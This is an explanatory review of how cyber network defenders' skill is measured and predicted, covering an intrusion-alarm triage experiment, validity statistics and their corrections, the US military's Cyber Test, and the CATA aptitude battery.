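# Predictors and Measures of Cyber Defender Skill

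## Measuring defender skill and judging what predicts it

A network defender watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and responds to any that appear. Defenders work alone or in teams and are also called the blue team. Employers and armies want to predict who will be good at this work. They have looked at years of experience, certifications, security knowledge, aptitude tests built for military selection, and hands-on tests in which candidates do a sample of the job. Each of these is a predictor, and the performance it is meant to forecast is the outcome measure. Defender skill also matters to anyone who tests an AI attack agent against human defenders, because beating weak defenders is little evidence of the agent's ability.

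### An experiment with fifty alarms

People differ a great deal even on a small, tightly defined task. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had 52 volunteers, mostly students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, act as junior analysts using a simulated intrusion detection system, which is software that raises alerts about suspicious network activity. Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", meaning that one account had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both over ordinary internet providers, were a real alarm. Logins from Miami and London less than an hour apart were a false alarm if the Miami login came through a mobile carrier, because a phone abroad often contacts its home network first. Participants had a playbook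 of such rules and either escalated each alarm to a senior colleague or dismissed it.

One group of 25 people judged the same 25 real and 25 false alarms. The best caught every real alarm, and the worst caught 31%.

That percentage is a hit rate (Layman and Roden call it sensitivity), the share of real attacks that a defender flags. A defender's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events the defender flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks. Layman and Roden use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of the system's alarms that are false, which measures the software, not the defender.

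A second group of 26 had only seven real alarms among fifty. Their median hit rate was 0.86 against 0.83 in the first group, no significant difference, but their median precision was 0.33 against 0.80. Most of that drop follows arithmetically from the smaller share of real alarms, though Layman and Roden may also be right to suggest that people who see few real alarms never learn what one looks like, or escalate doubtful cases to be safe. A defender who escalates six of the seven real alarms and 12 of the 43 false ones has a hit rate of 0.86, a false-alarm rate of 0.28, and a precision of 6 out of 18, or 0.33, the same as the group's median. If half the alarms were real, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.75. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare defenders who faced different mixes of events. Hit rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate, because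 anybody can reach a 100% hit rate by escalating everything.

Some of the spread from 31% to 100% probably reflects boredom rather than skill. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a master's thesis on the same sessions, reports that the fastest quarter of participants had lower hit rates, and that all of them came from two courses whose students could earn extra credit for turning up. The thesis also compares participants by background, but this comparison tells us next to nothing about the effect of experience. Mean precision was 0.77 for the two cyber security specialists and 0.49 for novices, but both specialists happened to be in the half-and-half group, where the average for everyone was 0.75, while the novices were spread over both groups.

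The thesis and the later paper also differ on which alarms were real. Roden counted two real alarms in the second group, while the paper lists seven. The group's mean hit rate was 0.98 by Roden's count and 0.69 by the paper's. The average completion times match to the second decimal, so both sets of results come from the same people making the same decisions. The rarity of real alarms seemed to make people better at catching attacks in the thesis, but that effect disappears when the same decisions are scored by the paper's count.

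The answer key in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) was based largely on Roden's judgement, from work as a security analyst at the university. Roden and Layman checked the alarms as exam setters check questions, by comparing how many of the seven best and seven worst performers overall got each one right. If six of the best and three of the worst are right, the discrimination index is (6 − 3)/7, or 0.43, which counts as good. About half the alarms scored above 0.4. At least one had a negative index, meaning that weak performers got it right more often than strong ones. Several of the hardest alarms in the half-and-half group depended on the point about mobile phones, which was near the end of the playbook, so they may have measured who read to the end.

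### Detection and response

This experiment stopped at escalating an alarm, but much of a defender's job comes after that. Roden summarises interviews that D'Amico and colleagues held with 41 analysts, from which they drew six roles. In triage, an analyst takes a first look and discards false alarms. Escalation analysis involves looking more closely at what is left, correlation analysis involves searching for patterns across current and past data, and threat analysis involves trying to work out who the attacker is and what they want. Incident response analysis involves recommending or carrying out a course of action once somebody has confirmed an attack, and forensic analysis involves preserving evidence for investigators.

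The early stages are mostly sorting. At Roden's university, the monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day and marked some 10,000 "notable behaviors", of which two to four were security incidents. A person doing this needs to stay alert through long periods without an incident and remember what normal activity looks like.

Responding to an incident is different work from detecting one. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists 29 tasks for the incident response role in the NICE Framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs. One is identifying anomalous network activity. Others include determining an incident's scope, urgency and impact, handling it in real time, collecting what the intruder left behind, recommending fixes, coordinating with other teams and writing reports. The responder already knows that something is wrong, so the hard part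 is reconstructing what happened from partial evidence and choosing what to shut down while the intruder may still be active.

Detection and incident response may require different skills. A patient, accurate triage analyst might freeze in an emergency, and a gifted incident handler might lose attention while monitoring alarms. This is inferred only from what the jobs involve. Scoring the same people on both tasks would show how closely the two skills are related. Until someone does that, a predictor of detection skill should not be assumed to predict response skill.

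### Predictive validity and its complications

Predictive validity is the correlation between a predictor and a later outcome measure. Correlations, written r, run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose five defenders score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test and later catch 4, 3, 6, 5 and 7 attacks out of ten. The test ranks them almost correctly, and r is 0.8. Real predictors of job performance have much lower correlations. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a candidate in the top half on the test has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the job when r is 0.3, and a 67% chance when r is 0.5. Researchers often square r to get the share of variation in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, which is 9% when r is 0.3 and 25% when r is 0.5.

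An employer who already uses one test will want to know what a second would add. That improvement is incremental validity, and it depends on how far the two tests overlap. For two predictors with validities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and a correlation of $r_{12}$ with each other, the validity of the best combination is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}}$$

If two tests each have a validity of 0.40 and are uncorrelated, their combined validity is 0.57, a gain of 0.17 over either test alone. If they correlate at 0.8, their combined validity is 0.42, a gain of only 0.02. A new cyber aptitude test that mostly repeats a general intelligence test can therefore have respectable validity and still be nearly useless to an army that already gives everyone the intelligence test.

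Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same people, across its items or across repeated sittings. In the alarm experiment, with 25 real alarms and an average hit rate of 0.78, luck alone would give people's hit rates a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.08. The actual figure was 0.19, so most of the spread came from lasting differences between people, whether in skill or in effort. With only seven real alarms, luck alone would give about 0.17, and the actual figure was 0.25. Kuder and Richardson's formula 21, a standard estimate for items marked right or wrong, gives a reliability of about 0.84 with 25 real alarms and 0.60 with seven. A realistic scenario is therefore a noisy measure of the individual defender, because it contains very few attacks.

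A test can be consistent across its items without being consistent over time. Lif, Sommestad and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, found item-based reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.86 for the two halves of a Swedish test, but a correlation of only 0.60 between the overall scores of people who took it twice, about 15 months apart, before and after their training. Unreliability in either a predictor or a performance measure lowers the correlation observed between them. If a predictor's true correlation with performance is 0.50 and the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the expected observed correlation is 0.50 × √0.60, or 0.39.

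Range restriction has a similar effect and causes more argument. Go back to the five defenders and suppose the employer had hired only the top three. Their test scores are 3, 4 and 5 and their catches 6, 5 and 7, and among them r is 0.5 instead of 0.8. The test is as good as it was. It has simply done part of its work already, by removing the people it would have ranked low. Studies of selected recruits run into this all the time, and the usual remedy is a formula:

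$$R = \frac{(S/s)\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (S^2/s^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

Here r is the correlation among the people selected, s is the standard deviation of their test scores, S is the standard deviation in the whole pool, and R estimates the correlation in the whole pool. Lif and colleagues applied the formula to Sweden's general enlistment test. Among 27 conscripts who finished cyber training, the test correlated at 0.22 with course scores, and the standard deviation of test scores in the full conscript population was 2.25 times theirs. The numerator is 2.25 × 0.22 = 0.495, and the denominator is √(1 + 0.22² × (2.25² − 1)) = √1.197 = 1.094. Dividing gives a correlation of 0.45, which raises the share of variation accounted for from 5% to 20%.

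The formula produces this large increase without adding any information. It assumes that people were selected on the test itself, and that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. Swedish recruiters also considered interests, physical abilities and psychological assessments, and Lif and colleagues acknowledge that their correction is a simplification. With 27 people, a conventional 95% interval around the correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.17 to 0.55, and applying the formula to both ends widens it to −0.37 to 0.83.

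### Four kinds of outcome

Whatever the statistics, a validity figure is only as good as the outcome behind it. Research on defenders has relied on four.

Course grades are plentiful and easy to collect. They measure how well someone learns about security in a classroom, which is related to defending a network but not the same. Lif and colleagues point out that their grades came from academic courses known to depend heavily on general intelligence, and that group assignments blurred the individual scores. The dependence on intelligence gives cognitive tests an advantage in predicting these grades. Lif and colleagues suspect that technical knowledge might predict ratings or exercise scores better than it predicted grades, but the study had neither.

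Supervisor ratings cover months of actual work, including teamwork and dependability, but a supervisor can't mark a defender down for an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Roden cites a 2018 study by IBM Security and the Ponemon Institute in which organisations took 197 days on average to identify a breach, so an annual review could take place before a breach is discovered. Ratings also reflect different qualities from grades. In a study of 139 cyber security workers that Lif and colleagues describe, superiors' ratings correlated at 0.30 with conscientiousness and 0.29 with problem-solving ability, and had no significant relationship with technical knowledge. Technical knowledge may still be useful to defenders, since supervisors may not see it at work, or everyone in those jobs may already have enough of it.

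A major advantage of simulated detection is that the correct answer for every event is known, but it leaves out parts of real analysts' work. The alarm experiment, for example, used one type of alarm, gave participants the rules on the spot, had no response phase and took a median of about 15 minutes. Real analysts also rely on knowledge of their own network, which participants cannot have for an invented company.

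Live exercises come closest to the real job. Defenders work on a cyber range, an isolated network built for training or experiments, and must detect and respond to an opponent who adapts. But they know an attack is coming soon, so the exercise leaves out the long wait for an attack that is part of the real job. Exercises also often score the team as a whole, which makes it hard to tell what any one member contributed.

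That last pair reflects a more general distinction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest for a short while, from typical performance over a long stretch. Its example of maximum performance is a 1980s US Army project in which soldiers did set tasks, such as repairing a radio, while an observer ticked off the steps. Exercises and simulations also measure maximum performance, at least for participants who care about the result. Watching alarms on a night shift is typical performance, which cognitive ability should predict less well because effort matters more.

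### What predicts performance in other jobs

Psychologists have studied personnel selection for about a century, and at least some of their findings presumably apply to defenders. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, long the standard reference, ranked hands-on tests (work samples) first with a validity of 0.54, followed by cognitive ability and structured interviews at 0.51 each. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and lowered many of the figures.

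| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |

Years of experience, already a weak predictor, fell from 0.18 to 0.07. The ranges in the last column matter as much as the averages. A structured interview may be excellent in one organisation and mediocre in another, and the ranges overlap too much to tell from the ranking which method would suit a particular security team.

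Most of the reductions come from Sackett and colleagues' decision not to correct for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for doing so. The correction requires the spread of scores among applicants, which most studies lacked. In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people already in the job, usually with a test that had not been used to hire them. Earlier summaries took the amount of restriction from the minority of studies that followed applicants, where selection on the test could have narrowed the range sharply, and applied it to all the rest. Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results.

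Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean there was none. They cite evidence that the spread of scores among job holders averages about 0.70 of the spread among applicants for cognitive tests and 0.90 for personality tests, so never correcting would underestimate the validity of cognitive tests most. They would rather use the spread from national norms for applicants, adjusted downwards, than assume no restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answer that they do favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists. They also revisit the US Employment Service studies behind the old figure for cognitive ability. Hunter's 1983 analysis put the ratio of the two spreads at 0.67, but they get 0.86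 from a later re-extraction of the same reports. For an observed correlation of 0.25, the formula above gives 0.36 with the first ratio and 0.29 with the second.

On cognitive ability, newer data favour the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Even with Hunter's ratio and an allowance for unreliable ratings, 0.16 rises only to roughly 0.30, well below the older figure of 0.51. Critics can defend that figure only by arguing that the recent studies are unrepresentative. Some did, suspecting that many came from researchers trying to promote rival tests. Sackett and colleagues compared studies with and without that aim and found no difference in validity. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues,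 including Oh, continue the critics' case in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

This dispute matters less for selecting defenders than it may seem to, because military testers often know the spread of scores in the whole recruiting pool, at least for the general enlistment test, and both camps accept a correction in that case. The bigger limitation is that nearly all these figures concern supervisors' ratings of overall performance, which Sackett and colleagues concede may be a deficient measure. Cognitive ability has predicted training performance much better, although nobody has yet reworked those estimates in light of the dispute. Hands-on tests and job knowledge tests are valid predictors, but they make sense only for candidates who have already learned the work, so an army choosing among untrained eighteen-year-olds has to test for something else.

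## The Cyber Test used in US military enlistment

Recruiters can test what untrained applicants already know about computers. The US armed forces do this with the Cyber Test, which has 29 multiple-choice questions and takes 15 to 20 minutes. Its original name was the Information/Communications Technology Literacy test, so many reports call it the ICTL.

The Cyber Test supplements the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), a set of nine tests that all the services use to select and assign enlisted recruits. Two verbal and two mathematical tests from the battery make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which determines who may enlist and also serves as a measure of general mental ability. The other tests cover subjects such as electronics, science and car repair. Each service combines the scores in its own ways to decide who qualifies for which job.

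### Why its makers tested knowledge

In 2005 the Defense Department began a review of the ASVAB, partly out of concern that its content had become dated. The following year an expert panel made 22 recommendations, including one to develop a test of computing literacy, and the Air Force took the lead. Trippe and colleagues (2014), who developed the test, describe their work in *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test*. They started with 79 statements of what computing staff need to know, mostly from civilian sources, and interviewed 72 military specialists about which ones suited beginners. The revised list had 39 statements.

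The specialists also considered reasoning very important, and many mentioned puzzles like Sudoku. But the ASVAB already measured reasoning well, so the developers expected more reasoning questions to add little. The new test had to predict something the ASVAB missed, run on the ASVAB's computers, and last only about 20 minutes.

The Cyber Test's developers drew on work from the Second World War, when Army Air Forces psychologists found that tests of factual knowledge were among their best predictors. The theory was that people who know a lot about a subject have usually chosen to spend time on it, so their scores reflect interest and motivation as well as ability. Applicants can falsely claim to love computers more easily than they can fake knowing what a network protocol is. In much the same way, the ASVAB's car repair test picks out people who work on cars for fun.

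The developers tried out 148 knowledge questions, 44 logic questions and a set of questions about people's backgrounds on 684 Air Force recruits and Navy trainees. People who said they had built or repaired computers tended to know more, as the theory predicts. The developers later dropped the background questions, which predicted little and were prone to exaggerated answers.

*Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions* (Canali, Wind and Willford, 2017) breaks down the finished test as 36% software tools and PC setup, 27% networking, 23% security, and 14% programming and web development. Sample topics include whether a task calls for a spreadsheet or a word processor, what IP addresses and viruses are, and how data formats differ. A teenager who runs the family's home network would have an advantage. None of the listed content resembles an analyst's daily work, such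 as judging an alert.

### How well it predicts course grades

The main validation covered 1,127 students on six Air Force and two Navy courses, in subjects from ground radio to network intelligence. The students took the Cyber Test at the start of training, along with a figural reasoning test (reasoning with shapes) and the background questions. Trippe and colleagues compared the results with final grades. This early version of the Cyber Test seems to have included logic questions, but the current one covers only the four knowledge areas.

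| Measure | Correlation with grades | Corrected for range restriction | Gain over AFQT | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFQT | 0.41 | 0.73 | | |
| Cyber Test | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| ASVAB electronics test | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Figural reasoning | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Background questions | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The corrected figures are estimates for everyone who applies to enlist. They include the well-known 0.73 and 0.64, and the corresponding gain is 0.022. The uncorrected figures are 0.41 and 0.37, with a gain of 0.051. The gain accounts for about 4 percentage points of the variation in grades before correction and 3 after it, so describing it as under 1% is wrong.

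Some of the gain may be luck. Adding any test to a prediction, even one made of random numbers, nearly always raises the correlation slightly in the sample. With classes this small, the expected rise is about 0.007, which is about as much as the background questions added. The Cyber Test added much more. It also did better than the electronics test, which the services were already using to fill several of these jobs.

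The Navy then changed its course for cryptologic technicians who work on networks, so the developers tested another 118 trainees, 42 of whom failed to graduate. This time the Cyber Test correlated more strongly with average marks than the AFQT did, at 0.46 against 0.40, and the two together reached 0.52. After correction for range restriction, the AFQT had the higher correlation, at 0.79 against 0.69, and the gain from adding the Cyber Test to the AFQT fell from 0.12 to 0.02.

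### Why a valid test adds so little

The Cyber Test predicts nearly as well as the AFQT, but adding it to the AFQT yields a gain of only 0.022 because the two tests overlap. Under the formula for combining two predictors, the corrected figures imply that the tests correlate at about 0.70 among applicants. The pilot study estimated correlations of 0.55 to 0.77 for the knowledge questions.

Imagine a test that correlated at 0.70 with the AFQT and had no other connection with grades. It would still correlate with grades at 0.70 × 0.73, or 0.51, simply because bright people would do well on both. The Cyber Test reaches 0.64, and only the excess over 0.51 is new information. If the part of the Cyber Test score that the AFQT could have predicted is removed, the remainder correlates with grades at

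$$\frac{0.64 - 0.51}{\sqrt{1 - 0.70^2}} \approx 0.18$$

The remainder is unrelated to the AFQT, so the squares of the two correlations can be added, giving a combined validity of √(0.73² + 0.18²), or 0.75. The same calculation on the uncorrected figures gives the remainder a correlation of about 0.21. The Cyber Test therefore adds roughly the same amount of new information in both cases, but this raises validity less when the AFQT's own validity is 0.73 than when it is 0.41. The smaller gain applies to a service choosing from all applicants, and the larger gain to a school choosing among recruits who have already qualified.

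Other findings also suggest that the test partly measures general ability. In the same research programme, Cyber Test scores predicted grades on a course for the Security Forces, the Air Force's military police. Trippe and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted the scores better if it treated the Cyber Test as partly a verbal test.

They still argue that the test is useful, for two reasons. Even a gain of 0.02 can be useful when a service is sorting very large numbers of people. The real gain may also be larger, because the services use the AFQT as a pass mark, which ignores all differences among those who pass. The second argument is reasonable, but the services also apply a pass mark to the Cyber Test, which wastes information in the same way.

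### The Army's evaluation

The Army tried the current version of the test on trainees for two jobs that involve running networks. In *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test*, Trippe, Jose and colleagues (2016) tested 1,805 future information systems operator-analysts and 314 future network node operators in their first week of job training, then collected results as the training ended.

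Among the operator-analysts, scores correlated at 0.41 with final grades and 0.33 with ratings by fellow trainees. In both cases the gain over the AFQT was 0.06, or 0.04 after correction. The gains over the ASVAB composite that the Army already used for this job were 0.03 and 0.04. About 70% of those who scored below 45 graduated without failing any part of the course, compared with about 90% of those who scored 55 or more. Among the node operators, scores correlated at 0.46 with grades but only 0.15 with ratings, and the latter correlation could easily be due to chance in a group of 168.

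The ratings are the closest this research comes to measuring job performance, but they are crude. Each trainee had about three raters, whose combined judgement had a reliability of between 0.5 and 0.6. Trainees rated the operator-analysts on six things, including network security and troubleshooting, but gave each person nearly the same score on all six. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general impression of a classmate, and cannot show whether the Cyber Test predicts security skill.

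The Army study also provided a separate test of the developers' theory that knowledge reflects interest. Operator-analysts with higher Cyber Test scores felt that the job suited them better. The correlation was 0.29, against 0.20 for the AFQT, and the Cyber Test's gain of 0.10 was larger than its gain for grades. This fits the theory, although people who arrive knowing more may just find the course easier and enjoy it for that reason. High scorers were also slightly less inclined to re-enlist (a correlation of −0.15).

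### Differences between groups

A test of acquired computer knowledge may penalise people who had less chance to learn it. Trippe and colleagues compared group scores among more than 50,000 applicants. Men outscored women by 0.44 standard deviations on the Cyber Test, compared with 0.30 on the AFQT and 0.83 on the electronics test. White applicants outscored Black applicants by 0.55, compared with 0.81 on the AFQT and 1.00 on the electronics test. White applicants outscored Hispanic applicants by 0.36, compared with 0.48 on the AFQT.

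The Cyber Test disadvantages women less than the older technical tests do, but more than the AFQT does. Gaps of this size matter most when the cut-off is high. If men's and women's scores are equally spread out, 16% of men and about 7% of women would pass a cut-off one standard deviation above the male average.

A gap in scores between groups doesn't prove that a test is unfair, since the groups may also differ in later performance. In the Army study, the Cyber Test's correlation with grades was 0.43 for men and 0.28 for women, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trippe and colleagues found that the test predicted significantly less well for minority trainees in only one case, which was how well Hispanic trainees felt the job suited them.

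### Adaptive testing and outdated questions

On a fixed test, strong applicants waste time on easy questions and weak ones guess at hard ones. Koch, Trippe and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Test Development*, describe work on an adaptive version, in which a computer chooses each question in light of the answers so far. The underlying model gives the probability that a person of ability θ will answer a question correctly:

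$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-1.7a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it, and c allows for guessing. Ability is measured in standard deviations from the average. For a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, an average applicant has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 98% for someone two standard deviations above average and 27% for someone two below, which is barely better than a guess. The answer therefore provides a good deal of information about people near the average and very little about people far from it.

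An adaptive test typically starts with an estimate that the applicant has average ability and a question that is informative at that level. After each answer, the computer revises the estimate and looks for the most informative question at the new level, so a right answer usually leads to a harder question. The computer also has to balance the topics and avoid using the best questions so often that applicants pass them on to others.

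An adaptive test requires plenty of questions at every level of difficulty, but the Cyber Test's questions were concentrated near the cut-off, towards the top of the range. The developers tried out 242 new questions on about 87,000 applicants between 2016 and 2018 and kept 117. They rejected questions most often for poor statistics, and many of these were so hard that applicants were close to guessing. Experts find it difficult to judge what a beginner will find easy, so the developers trained their writers with sample questions before commissioning an easier batch of 215. As of late 2018, they had not yet simulated the adaptive test or put it into use.

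Reviewers also removed 12 of the 58 questions in the original forms and 11 of the 118 written in 2014, usually because the questions mentioned outdated software such as Windows XP or outdated habits such as connecting devices by cable. Most of these questions still worked statistically, but the reviewers expected them to get worse. Reasoning tests need much less of this upkeep. The developers can reduce it by testing fundamentals. The 23 military specialists they surveyed expected knowledge of bits and bytes, binary numbers and basic network terms to stay current longest.

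### How the services use it

The usual pass mark is 60. Scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 among young Americans in general, so roughly 16% of them would score 60 or higher. The benefit of passing depends on the service.

The Air Force introduced the test in June 2014 as a second chance for applicants who missed the normal ASVAB cut-off for a cyber job by five percentile points or fewer. They could still qualify with a 60 on the Cyber Test. The Army began using it the same month as an additional requirement for two cyber jobs, according to Canali and colleagues. Applicants for those jobs needed both a 60 on the test and a 112 on an ASVAB composite. Both services were still using the test when the Army published a report on cyber selection in 2022.

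The Navy's rules resemble the Air Force's. Under its January 2026 job requirements (MyNavyHR, 2026), the Cyber Test is one of several ways new recruits can qualify for technical jobs, including Information Systems Technician and Cyber Warfare Technician. The most demanding Cyber Test route, apparently the one for Cyber Warfare Technicians, requires a score of at least 60 on the test and a combined score of at least 176 on the test, verbal and mathematics knowledge. Recruits can also qualify for that job on ASVAB scores alone.

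### Tests that need no computing knowledge

A knowledge test can overlook talented people who have had little contact with computers. The services have also tried to measure aptitude more directly. The Air Force's Electronic Data Processing Test consists of verbal and pictorial analogies, arithmetic problems, and sequences and patterns. *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard?*, by Saner, Bloomfield and Campbell, examined how this test and other measures related to results on the Air Force's course for cyber operators.

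Students needed less remedial training if they had higher scores on the test, more education, or higher scores on the ASVAB's mechanical composite. The general composite, which covers verbal and mathematical ability, predicted who would finish the course, although 92% of students did. The electrical composite, which includes science and electronics, predicted grades in the Windows and Linux parts of the course, where students were most likely to fail. Saner and colleagues conclude that selectors should consider both ability and knowledge. But they report only the direction of these relationships, so their results cannot show how much the Electronic Data Processing Test would add to the ASVAB.

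Staff said that the course crammed a lot of material into a short time, and that students' motivation varied and was hard to measure. Bunting's *Cyber Aptitude and the Science of Intellectual Assessment* describes 30 hours of interviews that the same University of Maryland centre had held with 11 current and former students on government cyber security courses, covering 14 possible sources of mental difficulty. The centre also developed the Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment, a battery of cognitive tests.

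The Army also commissioned a new test, requesting proposals in U.S. Army Research Institute's *Development of a Common Cyber Capabilities Test* (2016). *Common Cyber Capabilities Assessment* (Adis, Wind and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting test. Test takers play a new employee at a futuristic company that moves people through vacuum tubes. They study training modules about the company and its equipment, then apply what they learned to problems on the job. Because nobody has worked with vacuum-tube transport, prior knowledge of computers should give no advantage. The test measures seven abilities: critical thinking, deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning, solving complex problems, learning new material, focusing on what matters while ignoring distractions, and troubleshooting.

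The last two seem especially relevant to detecting and investigating intrusions. But the first trial involved only 67 people and compared their scores with their results on other tests, not with grades or job performance. Scores had small to medium correlations with general intelligence, so the test could add information beyond a general intelligence measure, but the trial didn't show that it does.

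Later results seem to have been disappointing. The U.S. Army Research Institute's notice *Refinement of the Common Cyber Capabilities Assessment* (2023) invited proposals to revise the test. One prospective bidder asked about the notice's reference to the "low predictive utility of many of the constructs". The Army replied that a report on how well the test predicted outcomes was under review. It wanted to keep all seven abilities but measure them differently, in a test of no more than 30 to 40 minutes.

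### From course grades to defending a network

None of the Cyber Test validations described here followed people beyond the end of training. The Army's next study, of soldiers bound for two cyber jobs, had 97 participants by late 2017 and was designed to collect outcomes late in a course or just after it. Lif and colleagues likewise could check the knowledge part of Sweden's test for conscript cyber soldiers only against course scores. None of these studies tested whether high scorers later detect more intrusions or respond to them better.

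The Cyber Test's correlation of 0.64 with course grades is not enough to show how well it predicts later performance as a defender. Suppose grades correlate at 0.40 with that performance. If the test is related to performance only through whatever produces good grades, it would correlate with performance at 0.64 × 0.40, or about 0.26. But the test could also be related to performance in other ways, positively or negatively, and these two correlations are consistent with anything from −0.45 to 0.96. The test might predict performance on the job better than it predicts grades if it reflects a lasting interest in computers. It might predict job performance less well if watching alarms bores people who like building computers.

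The test's content is another reason for caution, because it measures preparation for a course much more than skill in defence. When Koch and colleagues updated the test's outline, they asked their 23 specialists to rate 61 statements from the NICE Framework alongside the existing content. None of the 61 met the standard for inclusion, which required that most specialists want recruits to have the knowledge before enlisting. Knowledge of security threats and vulnerabilities was among the ten statements rated most important, but it was left out because too few specialists expected it of recruits, whereas 78% expected recruits to know word-processing software. These choices make sense for a service that will teach security itself.

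The original specialists also considered abilities closer to detection, such as "problem sensitivity", the ability to notice that something is wrong or about to go wrong, even without being able to fix it. They rated nearly all the abilities on their list as very important, but a short knowledge test doesn't measure problem sensitivity directly.

The test is probably even less useful for comparing working defenders, because most of them presumably know basics such as what an IP address is. Their scores would cluster near the top, and this range restriction would hide most of any relationship between scores and job performance. The services could check that relationship directly for people tested as recruits, since they have Cyber Test scores going back to 2014 and some of those recruits have since spent years in cyber jobs. They could compare the old scores with later exercise results, or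 with accuracy in judging alerts, to see whether the test predicts anything about defence outside the classroom.

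## The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment and other cognitive batteries

The Cyber Test favours recruits who already know some computing. The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment (CATA) is meant to identify people who could become good at cyber work, even if they have never done it. Its developers, at the University of Maryland's Center for Advanced Study of Language, had earlier worked on a new version of the Defense Language Aptitude Battery, which the US military uses to choose people for language training. Candidates don't need to know the language beforehand. In 2013 the Defense Department asked for an evaluation of that battery as a model for cyber selection.

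### A common core and two axes

Campbell, O'Rourke and Bunting published CATA's design in 2015. As Waage and Morris (2015) explain in *Cyber Aptitude Assessment*, the battery tests critical thinking, which all cyber jobs require, and abilities that matter more in some jobs than in others. To match abilities to jobs, the designers placed jobs on two axes. The first separates real-time work from deliberate work, where there is time to think. The second separates proactive work, which the worker initiates, from reactive work, which responds to events or other people's actions.

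| Part of the battery | Abilities | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | Visuospatial working memory, rule induction, complex problem-solving, spatial visualisation, attentional capacity | All |
| Real-time action | Speed, scanning for patterns, resistance to interference | Attack, defence |
| Deliberate action | Tolerance of open questions, tolerance of risk | Development, forensics |
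| Proactive thinking | Modelling how a program runs, creativity | Attack, development |
| Reactive thinking | Anomaly detection, vigilance | Defence, forensics |

A network monitor does real-time, reactive work, sorting alerts as they arrive. According to the model, this requires the common core plus speed, pattern scanning, resistance to interference, anomaly detection and vigilance. An attacker also works in real time but chooses the target and the route, so needs creativity and the ability to model a program instead of anomaly detection and vigilance.

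Incident responders are harder to classify. While an intruder is active, their work is as urgent and reactive as monitoring. Afterwards, they may spend days reconstructing what happened. That work is closer to forensics, where tolerating unanswered questions matters more than speed. A single "defence" score may therefore suit monitoring staff better than incident responders.

The test's developers first matched abilities to jobs by hypothesis, and they have changed the matches several times. In 2014, Bunting listed vigilance as an ability for real-time work in general, and rule learning as one for developers. The 2015 design moved vigilance to reactive work and put rule induction in the common core. Pattern scanning counts as real-time in the 2015 design but as reactive in the commercial version, which the certification company EC-Council sells for $300 as *CyberQ Aptitude*. The test's developers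 don't seem to have published data to explain these changes. In *Assessing Aptitude and Talent for Cyber Operations*, Saner, Campbell and colleagues (2016) say that describing the range of cyber jobs is one of their biggest challenges.

### What test takers do

Shapebuilder is the subtest for visuospatial working memory in the 2015 design. O’Rourke, Pandža and Campbell (2017) describe it in *Creation of Spatial Mental Models with Figural Stimuli*. Two to four coloured shapes appear one after another on a four-by-four grid. The test taker has to reproduce the sequence in order, with the right shape and colour in each position. Remembering only the position earns partial credit.

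Rule induction means working out a rule from examples. The 2015 design measures it with Letter Sets, a long-established type of puzzle. For example, a test taker might see the groups BCDE, KLMN, PQRS, FGHK and UVWX and have to pick the one that doesn't belong. The answer is FGHK, because the letters in every other group are consecutive.

Resistance to interference is the ability to keep old information from intruding on a new task. In the usual form of the Recent Probes task, a person memorises a few items, such as K, R, T and M, and then says whether a test item was among them. The next set might be B, F, L and S, followed by the test item R. The correct answer is no, but R feels familiar from the previous set, so people tend to hesitate or get it wrong. An analyst faces a similar problem when an internet address from the last case turns up in the next one. CATA also includes a version with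 only one item to remember, which measures speed.

Vigilance tests, such as CATA's Pattern Vigilance, require people to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The anomaly detection test measures whether people notice information that is out of place in a larger context. For example, a login at three in the morning is suspicious only if that employee always works days.

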